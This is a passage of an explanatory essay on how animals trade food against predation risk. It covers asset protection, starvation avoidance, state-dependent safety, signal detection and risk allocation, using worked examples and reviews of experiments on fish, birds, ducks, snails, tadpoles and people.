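Gilliam's rule of minimising deaths per unit of growth leads to a different choice. Animals suffer 0.01 deaths per gram of growth in the safe habitat and about 0.017 in the rich one, so under this rule every animal should choose the safe habitat, whatever its size and however close the deadline. Ludwig and Rowe argue that such a rule cannot be optimal when reproduction happens on a fixed date, because it does not account for the time left.

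In Ludwig and Rowe's model, if predators catch larger animals less often, a small animal does best to start where it can grow at the lowest risk per gram gained. It should move to the richer, more dangerous habitat later, when its size gives it some protection. A shorter season forces more animals to make this move, and at a smaller size. More of them die, and the survivors end up smaller.

### A model of young salmon

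These examples assume that food is equally good all season and that each unit of growth is worth the same. *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002) tests whether Clark's two claims hold in a more realistic model. Young salmon grow by orders of magnitude during a season, and how fast they can grow depends on their size and the water temperature.

Reinhardt first used a simple model in which growth potential stayed constant through the season and the chance of surviving the winter rose linearly with size. This reproduced Clark's results. When Reinhardt put in a fitness function and environmental data from field studies, the asset-protection effect became stronger, with willingness to take risks falling more sharply as fish grew. But the seasonal pattern changed fundamentally. When Reinhardt simulated the poor feeding conditions typical of midsummer, the best policy was to forage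 harder in spring, before conditions got worse.

In the thesis from which this work grew, *The role of body size in the habitat choice and foraging behaviour*, Reinhardt reports that the coho salmon model, like earlier models, predicted that larger fish should take fewer risks, but it predicted the most risk taking in spring instead of late in the season. Live fish did not follow Clark's seasonal pattern either. In *Season- and size-dependent risk taking in juvenile coho salmon*, Reinhardt and Healey (1999) found no increase in risk taking between summer and autumn conditions.

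The decision rule suggests why the claim about assets is more robust than the claim about the season. Clark's seasonal pattern arises because V shrinks as the season runs out, but the other side of the inequality can also change with the season. Suppose the foraging animal (without the income) gains 1 per step for the first 100 steps and 0.3 per step after that, at the same 0.01 hazard. Late foraging is worthwhile only while 0.99(x + 0.3) > x, or while x is below about 30. The animal should therefore do its 99 steps of foraging early and hide once the food turns poor. This is the opposite of Clark's seasonal pattern, though the animal is following the same rule. An income for surviving would shift foraging back towards the end of the season, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

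Reinhardt also raised the overall level of predation in the model, and the fish ended the season smaller as a result. A fish that feeds less in summer is safer from predators, but it enters the winter smaller and is less likely to survive until spring.

### What permanent hiding requires

Hiding permanently can be the best policy. For the animal in the example, it is best once the animal's assets reach 99, or from the start if survival alone is worth 99 or more. This result depends on a free refuge, assets that the animal loses when it dies, and gains that shrink relative to what it already has.

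Real animals usually lose some of their reserves while hiding. Suppose that hiding drains 0.25 units of the asset per step, while foraging still adds 1 at a hazard of 0.01. By Křivan and Vrkoč's formula, the animal should forage until its asset reaches (1 + 0.25)/0.01 = 125. If it then hides, its asset starts to fall, so it has to go out again. In their model, it moves back and forth indefinitely, spending 80% of its time in the refuge and keeping the asset close to 125. Real animals cannot switch instantly, so their reserves would swing around that level.

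In the long run, the hazard does not change this 20%, because the animal must replace what it burns however dangerous the feeding place is. Greater danger does lower the level at which the animal holds its asset. Richer food reduces the time it spends outside to about 11% if each step of foraging adds 2 instead of 1. Someone who measured caution by time spent hiding would wrongly conclude that the animal had become more timid, when it was only eating faster. Křivan and Vrkoč's rule is myopic, meaning that the animal maximises its fitness over the next moment only. An animal that knew when the season would end might do better by planning ahead.

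Animals can also die in a refuge, from disease for example. *Ontogeny of energy allocation reveals selective pressure promoting risk-taking behaviour* lists such background mortality, which an animal cannot avoid by changing its behaviour, among the factors that promote risk taking in models. It has this effect when the animal can shorten its exposure by finishing sooner, but it makes no difference in the example with a fixed final date. A hazard that strikes foraging and hiding animals equally reduces both sides of the comparison by the same factor, so the animal still stops at 99.

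The stopping point also depends on how much of the asset is lost when the animal dies. If half of it survives (perhaps as young that can already fend for themselves), the animal loses half as much by dying and should forage until the asset reaches 198. If all of it survives, the animal has nothing to protect by hiding and should forage to the end. This last case usually applies to a trained agent, because the reward it has already earned stays in its return when the episode ends.

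Each foraging step in the example adds one unit, which is a 10% increase for an animal with 10 units and a 1% increase for an animal with 100. The hazard reduces the expected payoff by the same 1% at every step. Foraging stops being worthwhile when the proportional gain no longer makes up for that loss.

The best policy is different for other payoffs. If an animal needs at least 150 units to breed, it has nothing to lose before then and should keep foraging until it reaches 150, even though it has only a 22% chance of doing so. It should then stop at once, since it is well past 99. If the asset instead grows by 2% per step rather than by a fixed amount, each step multiplies the expected payoff by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. The animal should then never hide, however much it has accumulated, although fewer than 1% of animals that follow this policy will survive 500 steps.

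## How do hunger and energy reserves change the choice, and do animals follow the theory?

A marmot burns fat even while it sits in its burrow. In most of the examples so far, hiding either did no harm or reduced an asset that the animal could rebuild later. But an animal dies when its energy reserves reach zero, so it should accept more danger as it gets closer to that point.

Suppose each unit of fat halves the chance that a small bird will starve before it next finds food. With x units, its chance of surviving is V(x) = 1 − 0.5^x. To gain one more unit, it should accept a one-off risk of death of at most 1 − V(x)/V(x + 1). This is the calculation used earlier for fat storage, but with survival as the payoff.

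| Units of fat | Chance of starving | Highest risk worth taking for one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | any |

A bird with five units of energy should refuse a one-unit meal that carries a 2% risk of death. If it hides from a hawk for four hours and burns one unit an hour, it has one unit left. If its other prospects have not changed, it should now accept a risk of up to 33% for the same meal, even though the hawk is just as dangerous. Ecologists call this starvation avoidance. An overcautious bird can therefore take greater risks than a bolder one, because hunger eventually forces it out to feed, however dangerous it is then.

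For a trained agent, a fixed penalty per step reproduces only part of this effect. It discourages waiting, but the next unit of reward is worth the same however long the agent has waited. The designer could make the agent bolder as it waits by giving it a reserve that drains and ending the episode when the reserve runs out.

### How much fat should a bird carry?

Fat protects birds against starvation, but they often store much less than they could. A heavy bird takes off more slowly and climbs at a shallower angle, so it is easier to catch. It also has to spend more time feeding in the open to build up the fat.

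*The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off* puts the two dangers into one formula. Sometimes bad weather stops an animal from foraging, and it starves if the interruption outlasts its fat. If interruptions begin at a rate φ, and S(τ) is the chance that one lasts longer than the τ days the animal can live on its fat, total mortality is

μ = φS(τ) + predation rate

In an example with invented numbers, bad weather stops a bird from feeding once every 50 days and lasts a day on average, and the chance that it lasts longer than τ days is S(τ) = e^(−τ). Predators kill birds at a rate of 0.0005 a day, plus 0.0001 for each day's worth of fat. Mortality is lowest when the bird carries enough fat for 5.3 days. The best amount drops to 4.6 days if the predation rate doubles at every level of fat, and rises to 6.0 days if bad weather comes twice as often instead.

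Carrying too little fat is worse than carrying too much. In the original example, a bird with two days' worth of fat less than the optimum has 39% higher mortality, while one with two days' worth more has only 10% higher mortality. A bird that cannot control its reserves exactly should therefore aim above the optimum. If it is equally likely to end up two days above or below its target, it should aim for 6.6 days' worth of fat instead of 5.3.

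Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, found the same asymmetry in a more detailed model. At each step, their animal either rests in a safe refuge or forages, with a 40% chance of finding food and a small chance of meeting a predator. Predators are three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. With these settings, the animal does best to forage when it has 19 units of reserves or fewer and to rest when it has more. Its survival drops quickly if it uses a lower threshold and slowly if it uses a higher one, because long runs of bad luck are rare. The chance of finding nothing is about 0.6% over ten steps of foraging and 0.004% over twenty, so a little extra fat removes most of the danger of starving, and any more adds little protection.

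Few animals starve under the best policy, even though the danger of starvation largely determines what that policy is. In the weather example, starvation causes only about 9% of deaths under the best policy. Finding few starved birds therefore doesn't show that food hardly matters to them, because they may be avoiding starvation by taking risks with predators.

Higginson and colleagues also considered an animal that faces extra danger whenever it moves between its refuge and its feeding place. This animal should go out when its reserves fall to a lower threshold, come back when they reach an upper one, and otherwise carry on with what it was doing. Two animals with the same reserves and the same predators can therefore behave differently, one feeding and the other hiding, without either being too cautious.

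Fat also lets an animal stay in its refuge longer. *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* (McNamara, Houston and Higginson, 2015) models an animal that occasionally finds a brief glut of food. It can fatten up quickly and then rest, safe from predators, until its fat returns to the normal level, but being very fat makes it ill. It should fatten until a day of rest at its new weight is as deadly as an ordinary day of foraging. This policy becomes harmful if food is always plentiful and the predators disappear. The animal then stays at its glut weight and dies of obesity at about the rate at which its ancestors died of all causes, mostly predation.

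Some field observations fit the trade-off. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* reports that shorebirds and forest birds have come to carry less fat in midwinter over recent decades. Biologists link this change to the recovery of birds of prey after the pesticide DDT was banned in the 1970s. At high elevations, where winter food is scarce and predators are probably fewer, snowfinches are fattest in midwinter, according to *Beyond Circannual Fattening*. Neither pattern comes from an experiment, and the snowfinch researchers did not measure predation.

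### Ducks and great tits under threat

Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, tested whether birds lose weight when danger increases. They kept 42 teal and 28 tufted ducks in outdoor aviaries, in groups of 14, with unlimited food. In three separate weeks during the winter, they drove a radio-controlled car at some of the groups until the ducks took off, repeating this for 15 minutes at a time, two or four times each morning. They left one control group of each species undisturbed.

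Teal lost an average of 45 grams in a week with two disturbance sessions a day and 57 grams with four, compared with 19 grams in the control group. Tufted ducks lost 117 grams with four sessions a day, compared with 36 grams for their controls. The control ducks probably lost weight because handling stressed them. The disturbed birds ate less during those weeks and returned to normal afterwards. Their weight loss raised the ratio of available to required flight power by 7 to 10%.

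The energy burned in fleeing does not seem to explain the weight loss, since the tufted ducks lost the most weight in the week when they made the fewest escape flights. They also had enough time to eat, because the car disturbed them for at most an hour a day and both species feed mainly at night. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the ducks ate less in order to fly better. That is plausible, but each species had only one control aviary, and the experiment did not test whether lighter ducks escape real predators more often.

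The ducks could safely lose the weight because they still ended each week about 50% heavier than ducks whose reserves have run down. Small songbirds store little more than they need for the next night, and in similar experiments they lost only 2 to 5% of their weight, compared with 6 to 16% for ducks.

A later experiment on a songbird found no weight loss. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, caught 56 wild great tits in Sweden in winter and gave each bird two treatments of five or six days each. In the predation treatment, they flew a cardboard merlin over the cages, displayed a stuffed stoat and sparrowhawk, chased the birds and played alarm calls. In the starvation treatment, they halved the birds' food, cut it to a quarter for the last two days, and removed the food tray at unpredictable times.

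The theory predicts that the birds should get lighter under the first treatment and fatter under the second, but neither treatment changed their weight significantly. In the 42 birds whose metabolism the researchers measured, the resting metabolic rate fell by about 7% after the starvation treatment. If the birds used energy only for resting metabolism, this would make the same fat last about 8% longer. The birds therefore seem to have prepared for hunger by lowering their resting energy use, which is usually fixed in models of fat storage.

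The lack of response to predators is harder to interpret. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that different predators may call for different responses, and that these responses could have cancelled out because every bird faced a mixture of predators. The great tits may also have had too little fat to spare.

### Does hunger make animals gamble on food?

Hunger could also change how an animal responds to variance risk. The energy-budget rule generalises the opening section's example of a bird that needs enough food to last the night. If an animal expects to end the day with too little energy to survive, it should choose the more variable of two foods with the same average. If it expects to have more than enough, it should choose the steadier one. The yellow-eyed juncos behaved this way.

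Most later experiments have not found the same switch. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice chose between two levers that delivered the same amount of sugar solution on average, but one was more variable. Mice with enough food and water chose the levers equally often, whereas hungry or thirsty mice avoided the variable one. The experimenters took the rule to predict the opposite. Rats came closer to following the rule in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. They spent less time in patches with variable rewards when the next patch was near, but not when travel took longer and food was harder to get.

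The sequence of animals' choices also contradicts the rule. A bird that gambles because it is short of food has even less after losing, so under the rule it should gamble again. Houston and Rosenström note that monkeys and humans often do the opposite, repeating a gamble after a good result and abandoning it after a bad one.

These failures may occur partly because the rule applies only when an animal has to reach a fixed level of reserves by nightfall. Few laboratory animals are in that position, and Houston and Rosenström stress that low reserves alone do not make gambling the best choice. A hungry animal may therefore accept more danger from predators and still prefer steady food.

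### Are animals in good condition bolder?

The state-dependent safety hypothesis predicts that a well-fed animal will be less cautious than a hungry one, the reverse of the pattern described so far. An animal in good condition may be stronger and faster, or better at noticing predators. The open is then less dangerous for it than for a weak animal, so it can spend more time there.

The animal in the previous section stops foraging at 99 units. With 120 units, it should hide, because another step at a hazard of 0.01 loses it an average of 1.2 units and gains it only one. But if its good condition halves the hazard to 0.005, the expected loss is only 0.6 units, so it should forage. An observer who assumed that every animal faced the same hazard would think it reckless.

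The prediction depends on whether good condition means more fat or more muscle. Extra fat slows a bird's take-off, so a fat bird may face a higher predation risk than a lean one, whereas larger flight muscles should lower that risk.

The hypotheses also differ on whether differences in boldness last. Starvation avoidance, like asset protection, tends to erase them. According to *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, state-dependent safety lets bold animals stay bold because they gain condition, which makes them safer. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* concludes that state-dependent safety better explains lasting differences between individuals. It adds that animals in good condition may also become better foragers. Young meerkats in good condition, for example, spend more time learning to forage and become more efficient at it. This advantage could keep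 well-fed animals ahead even if hunger makes the others bolder.

### What 126 feeding experiments found

Moran, Sanchez-Tojar and colleagues (2020), in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high‐risk behaviours*, combined experiments in which researchers fed some animals better than others and then measured how the animals responded to predators or unfamiliar situations. Moran and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that favoured a particular answer. They screened 5,453 records and included 1,297 effects from 126 studies.

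Moran and colleagues found that poorly fed animals took, on average, about 26% more risk than well-fed ones (95% confidence interval 15 to 38%). When they accounted for how closely related the species were, the average stayed the same but the interval widened to roughly 9 to 46%. They had not expected a clear overall effect in either direction.

Results vary widely around this average. The researchers estimate that in a new experiment, poorly fed animals could plausibly take anywhere from about 60% less risk to almost four times as much. The type of behaviour measured accounts for some of this variation. The table converts some of their estimates to percentages.

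| Behaviour | Studies | Increase in poorly fed animals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding under threat of predation | 14 | 112% | 70 to 164% |
| Response to a predator | 34 | 21% | 2 to 43% |
| Leaving a shoal under threat of predation | 4 | 32% | −4 to 84% |
| Feeding in an unfamiliar place | 37 | 43% | 22 to 68% |
| Exploring an unfamiliar place | 33 | 12% | −5 to 32% |
| Coming out of a refuge into an unfamiliar place | 7 | 3% | −21 to 35% |

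The largest effect is on feeding under threat, the behaviour closest to the theory, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Hungry animals eat more even when they are safe, so part of the 112% increase may reflect appetite rather than a greater tolerance of danger. Appetite is less likely to explain the responses to predators, where the increase is much smaller. Coming out of a refuge resembles the marmot's decision, but the estimated effect is close to zero and very uncertain.

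Moran and colleagues predicted that poorly fed animals would take less risk in tests of their responses to predators, because they would be easier to catch. These animals took slightly more risk, which counts against state-dependent safety. State-dependent safety could still matter for other kinds of condition, such as armour or a venomous bite, that protect an animal more directly than a few weeks of good food.

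They also looked at each species' lifespan. A long-lived animal usually has more future reproduction to lose, so under asset protection it should be less willing to take risks. Maximum lifespan in years had no detectable influence on the difference between poorly fed and well-fed animals. When they used the logarithm of lifespan, which reduces the influence of a few very long-lived species, the difference was somewhat larger in longer-lived species, but the interval narrowly included zero. Most of the species were short-lived, so this was a weak test.

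The 26% figure may be somewhat too high. Moran and colleagues had to write to the researchers to get the numbers for 13 studies, and the average increase in those studies was about 11%, with an interval that included zero. The average increase was about 27% in studies that reported their results fully. Researchers may have been less likely to publish the details when hunger seemed to make no difference.

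### Do bolder birds die sooner?

If feeding in dangerous places gets animals killed, bold individuals might have shorter lives. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, followed 79 wild chickadees, small songbirds that spend the winter in Alberta, Canada. Each bird wore an electronic tag on a leg band, and eight feeders recorded the tag when the bird came to eat. The researchers sometimes placed a stuffed merlin near a feeder, played the calls chickadees make when they mob a predator, or did both. They then measured how long each bird took to resume feeding.

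After a threat, some birds returned to the feeders within minutes and others only after hours. The same birds tended to return early each time, and they also visited more often when there was no threat. On colder days, when they needed more energy, chickadees visited more often and generally came back sooner after a threat, as expected if they were avoiding starvation.

The following winter, 44 of the 79 birds were still using the feeders, and Mathot and colleagues assumed that the other 35 had died. Neither a bird's feeding rate nor the time it took to return predicted whether it survived. With so few birds, the study could have missed a moderately large effect in either direction.

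Bold birds may be killed by predators more often but starve less often, and these effects could roughly cancel out. Even a precise finding that boldness has no effect on survival would therefore not show that it is harmless. Mathot and colleagues did not know what had killed the missing birds. They suggest another possibility, that birds with high energy needs are also better at escaping predators, so starvation avoidance and state-dependent safety both make them bold. Moderately timid or reckless birds would also be hard to detect because survival changes little near the best level of caution.

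Evidence from other species is inconclusive. Moran and colleagues take a 2020 meta-analysis by Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä to show that animals with riskier habits tended to survive better in the wild, while Mathot and colleagues take the same meta-analysis to show that risk-taking does not reliably predict survival.

### Starvation avoidance or asset protection?

Starvation avoidance and asset protection both predict that poorly fed animals will be bolder, though this finding is often taken as support for asset protection. Under the decision rule from the previous section, an animal should accept extra danger if Δg·V′ is greater than Δμ·V. Hunger raises V′, the value of another unit of food (starvation avoidance), and lowers V, the value of the future that the animal stands to lose (asset protection). Feeding an animal less usually changes both V′ and V.

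Starvation avoidance and asset protection can differ greatly in size. In the table at the start of this section, the highest acceptable risk rises from 1.6% to 33% when the bird's fat drops from five units to one. Another unit of fat then adds 16 times as much to its chance of survival, while the chance of survival it stands to lose on the trip falls by only about a quarter. Almost all of the change in behaviour therefore comes from starvation avoidance rather than asset protection.

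Giving extra food to animals that already have plenty is one way to test whether they take risks only to avoid starvation. If they do, the extra food should make little difference. If they can turn it into growth or offspring, asset protection predicts that they will become more cautious. Moran and colleagues compared experiments that restricted food with experiments that added it. Animals on a restricted diet took about 26% more risk than those on a normal diet, while animals on a normal diet took about 22% more than those given extra food. The similarity suggests that starvation is not the whole explanation, but only nine studies supplied extra food, and the interval for their estimate ran from −4% to 55%.

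Another test is to compare animals that are equally hungry but have different futures. In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, researchers altered the body condition of sand knifefish and recorded their activity on moonlit nights, when foraging is more dangerous. Adults in poor condition took more risk than those in good condition, but juveniles showed no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted this because most adults get a single breeding season and have little time to build up reserves for it. Starvation avoidance alone would not obviously predict it, since thin juveniles can starve too. The result is better evidence against starvation as the only cause than for asset protection in particular, because the researchers' reason involves how much food helps the fish breed as well as how much they lose by dying. The two age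 groups also spent different lengths of time under the feeding treatment, which may have contributed to the result.

Moran and colleagues found a different pattern across species. Changing the diet of juveniles increased risk-taking by about 35%, while changing the diet of adults increased it by 13%, though the adult estimate is uncertain. The knifefish may be unusual because they breed late and briefly.

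A cleaner experiment would separate body size from hunger. Researchers could raise large and small fish of the same age, feed them until they were full, and then expose them to a predator. Starvation avoidance predicts little difference between the two groups. If large fish can expect more offspring, asset protection predicts that the small fish will still be bolder. To rule out state-dependent safety, the researchers would also have to measure how well each group escapes, because a difference in escape ability could hide the effect of assets or be mistaken for it.

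### People just above and just below a threshold

Social scientists disagree about whether poverty makes people take fewer risks or more. Someone with barely enough to live on cannot afford a loss, but someone who already has too little may feel they have little left to lose. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) borrowed a solution from the model of the small bird in winter. They propose that people try to stay above a "desperation threshold", the level of resources that covers their basic needs. People should therefore avoid gambles when they are just above the threshold and accept them when they are far enough below it.

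Suppose two people can choose between €400 for certain and a 50% chance of €800. One is €300 short of the rent and can pay it with the certain money, so gambling would be foolish. The other is €600 short, so the €400 would not be enough, but the gamble gives an even chance of paying. The risk here is variance risk, since neither person is in physical danger.

De Courson and colleagues tested the idea by surveying 472 adults in Britain and France every month for a year. Participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain amount that ranged from €100 to €700. The researchers counted people as risk avoiders if they never gambled and as risk takers if they gambled more than four times, which meant turning down a certain amount above the gamble's average payoff of €400.

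| Group | Risk avoiders | Risk takers |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 17.4% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by how secure people felt | 23.7% | 12% |

Both extremes of risk-taking were more common among the poorest, although the increase in risk takers was statistically significant only for the group that felt least secure. The evidence for a threshold is weaker. If there is one, risk-taking should fall as resources shrink and then rise again below the threshold. De Courson and colleagues found this V-shape clearly only when they used people's own sense of security and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point, and only 3.9% of the responses lay below that point. Anxiety could also make people both feel insecure and gamble. In addition, nobody in the survey stood to win or lose real money.

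These results may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. On average, the poorest participants gambled slightly less than the rest, so a study that reported only averages would have described them as cautious and missed the minority who took bad bets.

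## Does more danger always call for more caution?

An animal with only one decision to make should be readier to flee where predators are more common, but this can be wrong for an animal that faces the same danger repeatedly and is set back each time it flees.

### A single decision

A marmot feeding in the meadow hears a rustle, which could be a fox or the wind. It can make two mistakes. If it runs from the wind, it loses a meal, and if it ignores a fox, it may lose its life. Signal detection theory gives the best response to such an uncertain sign of danger. Let p be the probability that a predator is present, before the marmot hears anything, and let X be the strength of the signal. The marmot should flee when

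P(X | danger) / P(X | no danger) > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a needless flight) / (benefit of a justified flight)

Suppose X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no predator and on 2 when there is one. Suppose also that a needless flight lowers fitness by 1 unit and a justified one saves 10. If p is 0.1, the marmot should flee from any signal above 0.95. If p is 0.5, it should flee from any signal above −0.15. At this lower threshold, it runs from 56% of harmless noises, up from 17%, but ignores only 1.6% of real predators, down from 15%. The marmot is more cautious when its threshold is lower, so more danger calls for more caution.

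### Many decisions in the same danger

This calculation treats the two payoffs as fixed, but the marmot gains less by escaping if the meadow stays dangerous, because its future there is worth less. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found that more predators can make it best for prey to respond less to ambiguous cues. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, showed that this can happen even if the animal never risks starving.

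In the model, an animal has to build up its reserves to a certain level before it can breed. It burns one unit of reserves at each step and finds two if it forages, so it gains one unit by foraging and loses one by fleeing. At each step, a predator is present with probability p and kills the animal if the animal forages.

Let θ be the probability that the animal ever gets one unit above its present level. Let b be the probability that it forages at this step and survives, and a the probability that it flees and survives. If it forages successfully, it gains the unit at once. If it flees, it drops one unit and has to gain two, which it manages with probability θ × θ. Therefore

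θ = b + aθ²

This is a quadratic equation. Its larger root cannot be the answer, because it is above 1 whenever the animal can be killed, so

θ = [1 − √(1 − 4ab)] / (2a)

The chance of gaining k units is θᵏ, so the threshold that gives the highest θ is best at every level of reserves.

If predators are the only cause of death, an animal that flees from signals of strength x or more has

b = (1 − p) · P(X < x | no danger)

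a = (1 − p) · P(X ≥ x | no danger) + p · P(X ≥ x | danger)

This example uses the same bell curves as before, with p = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0. Then b = 0.9 × 0.841 = 0.757 and a = 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.841 = 0.227, so the formula gives θ ≈ 0.971. The table compares this case with a bolder threshold and with a more dangerous world.

| Danger p | Threshold | Forages safely (b) | Flees (a) | Killed | θ |
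|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.757 | 0.227 | 0.016 | 0.971 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.840 | 0.129 | 0.031 | 0.959 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.079 | 0.602 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.154 | 0.606 |

When p is 0.1, an animal that needs 20 units has a 56% chance of getting them with the cautious threshold of 1.0 and a 43% chance with the bolder threshold of 1.5. When p is 0.5, the bolder threshold is slightly better, even though it nearly doubles the chance of being killed at each step. The best threshold rises from about 0.61 to about 1.26 as p increases from 0.1 to 0.5.

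The reason is that a needless flight does far more harm in a dangerous world. With the best threshold at p = 0.1, θ is 0.976, and an animal that flees still has a 95% chance (0.976²) of reaching the level it would have reached by foraging safely. At p = 0.5, the best θ is only 0.612, and that chance falls to 37%. A needless flight therefore loses most of the animal's prospects, while a justified one saves a future that is worth much less than at p = 0.1. The ratio of this loss to this gain is about 33 times higher than at p = 0.1, but the odds that there is no predator, (1 − p)/p, are only nine times lower, so the animal should require a stronger signal before it flees. This resembles asset protection, since an animal with poor prospects has less to lose.

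With the best thresholds, the animal is bolder when p is 0.5 than when p is 0.1, but an observer would have to compare its responses to signals of the same strength to see this. The animal flees at 44% of steps when p is 0.5 and at 34% when p is 0.1, because there are more predators to flee from. Someone who only counted flights would therefore conclude that it had become more timid.

### Two conditions for the reversal

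More danger calls for less caution only if the danger lasts. Suppose p jumps to 0.5 for a single step and then returns to 0.1. The animal's future is still good, so it has a lot to protect. Its best threshold for that step is −0.49, which means running from 69% of harmless noises. If p stays at 0.5, it should run from only 10% of them. An animal that kept the threshold of −0.49 throughout a lasting danger would be overcautious in the sense used here, because it would have an 18% chance of ever gaining a unit, compared with 61% at the best threshold.

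Fleeing also has to use up reserves. If it uses none, an animal that flees keeps the same reserves, and the equation becomes θ = b + aθ, or θ = b/(1 − a). With p = 0.5, a threshold of 0 gives a 96% chance of eventually gaining the unit, and a threshold of −1 gives 99%. The animal can always improve its chances by waiting for surer signs of safety, so there is no limit to how long it should wait.

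McNamara and Trimmer's model also allows for background mortality, which limits the waiting. If this mortality is 1% per step and fleeing carries no other penalty, the best threshold falls from 0.28 at p = 0.1 to −0.26 at p = 0.5, so more danger again calls for more caution, as in the classical theory.

If fleeing does use up reserves and background mortality is the same 1% per step, the best threshold falls from 1.56 at p = 0.01 to 0.94 at p = 0.1, then rises to 1.29 at p = 0.5. When predators are very rare, the animal's prospects depend mostly on other causes of death. A few more predators hardly change those prospects, so the classical reasoning holds until predators become the main threat.

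### Saving caution for brief dangers

Danger usually comes and goes. Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, asked how an animal should divide its feeding and its caution between dangerous and safer periods. Their answer, the risk allocation hypothesis, is that it should be most cautious in dangerous periods that are brief and rare. If danger is frequent or long-lasting, the animal still has to eat, so it must be less cautious even while danger is present.

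The bird in the earlier example needs 20 units of food in ten hours. Its hazard is 0.001 times the square of its feeding rate in safer hours, and four times as high at the same feeding rate in dangerous hours. It is most likely to survive if it feeds four times as fast in safer hours as in dangerous ones.

| Dangerous hours out of ten | Feeding rate in dangerous hours | Feeding rate in safer hours |
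|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 1.54 | 6.15 |

The bird feeds almost three times as fast in a dangerous hour when nine of the ten hours are dangerous as when only one is. It also feeds much faster in the safer hours, when it most needs to spend its time eating rather than looking around. If danger instead becomes more intense but no more frequent, the bird should feed less in the dangerous hours and more in the safer ones. With five hours of each kind, making the dangerous hours 16 times as risky as the safer ones lowers its feeding rate from 0.80 to 0.24 in the dangerous hours and raises it from 3.20 to 3.76 in the safer ones.

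Experimenters often keep animals in safety and then expose them to a short burst of danger. Animals should be most cautious under these conditions, so Lima and Bednekoff warn that such experiments probably exaggerate how cautious animals are under chronic danger. The experiment with ducks and a radio-controlled car followed this pattern.

### Do animals relax when danger is constant?

Some animals behave as the risk allocation hypothesis predicts. *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto, 2010) describes consistent support from experiments on cichlid fish. In winter, wild elk were less vigilant where they met wolves more often. But of two closely related crayfish species, only one matched the hypothesis. *The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009) reviews the experiments up to that time and finds only mixed support. Studies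 that gave the animals longer to learn the pattern of danger were more likely to support the hypothesis.

The risk allocation hypothesis clearly failed in one experiment on pool frog tadpoles, which seemed well suited to testing it because they have to grow before their pond dries up. In *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues (2002) moved tadpoles between tubs with and without caged dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles. Different groups spent 17%, 50% or 83% of their time near a predator. The tadpoles were less active when a predator was there, but the share of time they spent near one did not affect their activity in either tub. Other groups spent half their time near either one predator or four. They became less active as the number of predators rose, but did not make up for it by being more active in the safe tub.

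Van Buskirk and colleagues suggest that the tadpoles found enough food without taking more risks. They grew well even when they spent 83% of their time in danger. Still, they averaged 434 milligrams at the end of the experiment, compared with 568 for tadpoles that never met a predator and were not moved between tubs, so their caution probably slowed their growth.

Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, gave snails much longer to learn. Some grew up in water that regularly received an extract of crushed snails, a reliable sign of predators, and others grew up without it. When they were 28 days old, Meuthen added either more extract or plain water to their tanks and counted how many crawled out of the water, which is how these snails escape. Among snails from safe water, the share outside rose from 6.9% to 12.5%. Among snails from dangerous water, it hardly changed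 (10.5% before and 10.3% after).

The muted response fits the hypothesis, but Meuthen counts it as only partial support. The snails from dangerous water responded less to both liquids, perhaps because opening the lid was itself alarming, and the reduction was not detectably larger for the extract. The hypothesis also predicts that these snails would be less cautious than the others in the calm before the disturbance. There is no sign that they were, possibly because they had unlimited food. In an earlier experiment on a marine snail, only starved animals showed any of the predicted pattern.

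Frequent danger can also make animals less responsive through habituation, in which they learn that a particular cue is harmless. Either risk allocation or habituation could explain why blackbirds in busy parks let people come closer. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto point out that risk allocation should reduce responses to every kind of predator, while habituation applies to the familiar cue. Researchers therefore approached the blackbirds on foot and with an unfamiliar radio-controlled vehicle, and concluded that both processes contributed.

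Animals may also be unable to keep track of how danger varies. Beauchamp and Ruxton (2011), in *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis*, argue that cognitive limits may stop animals from responding optimally, and that the hypothesis applies less widely than ecologists first thought. Simulations by Luttbeg (2015), in *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*, suggest that animals may not need to keep track. The simulated prey produced the predicted pattern because of their current energy and the number of feeding periods left, rather than any expectation about future danger. An animal that has spent a long time hiding is hungry, and hunger is enough to make it bolder. If Luttbeg is right, experiments with plentiful food were unlikely to show this pattern, however well the animals understood the danger.

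### Staying longer in a risky patch

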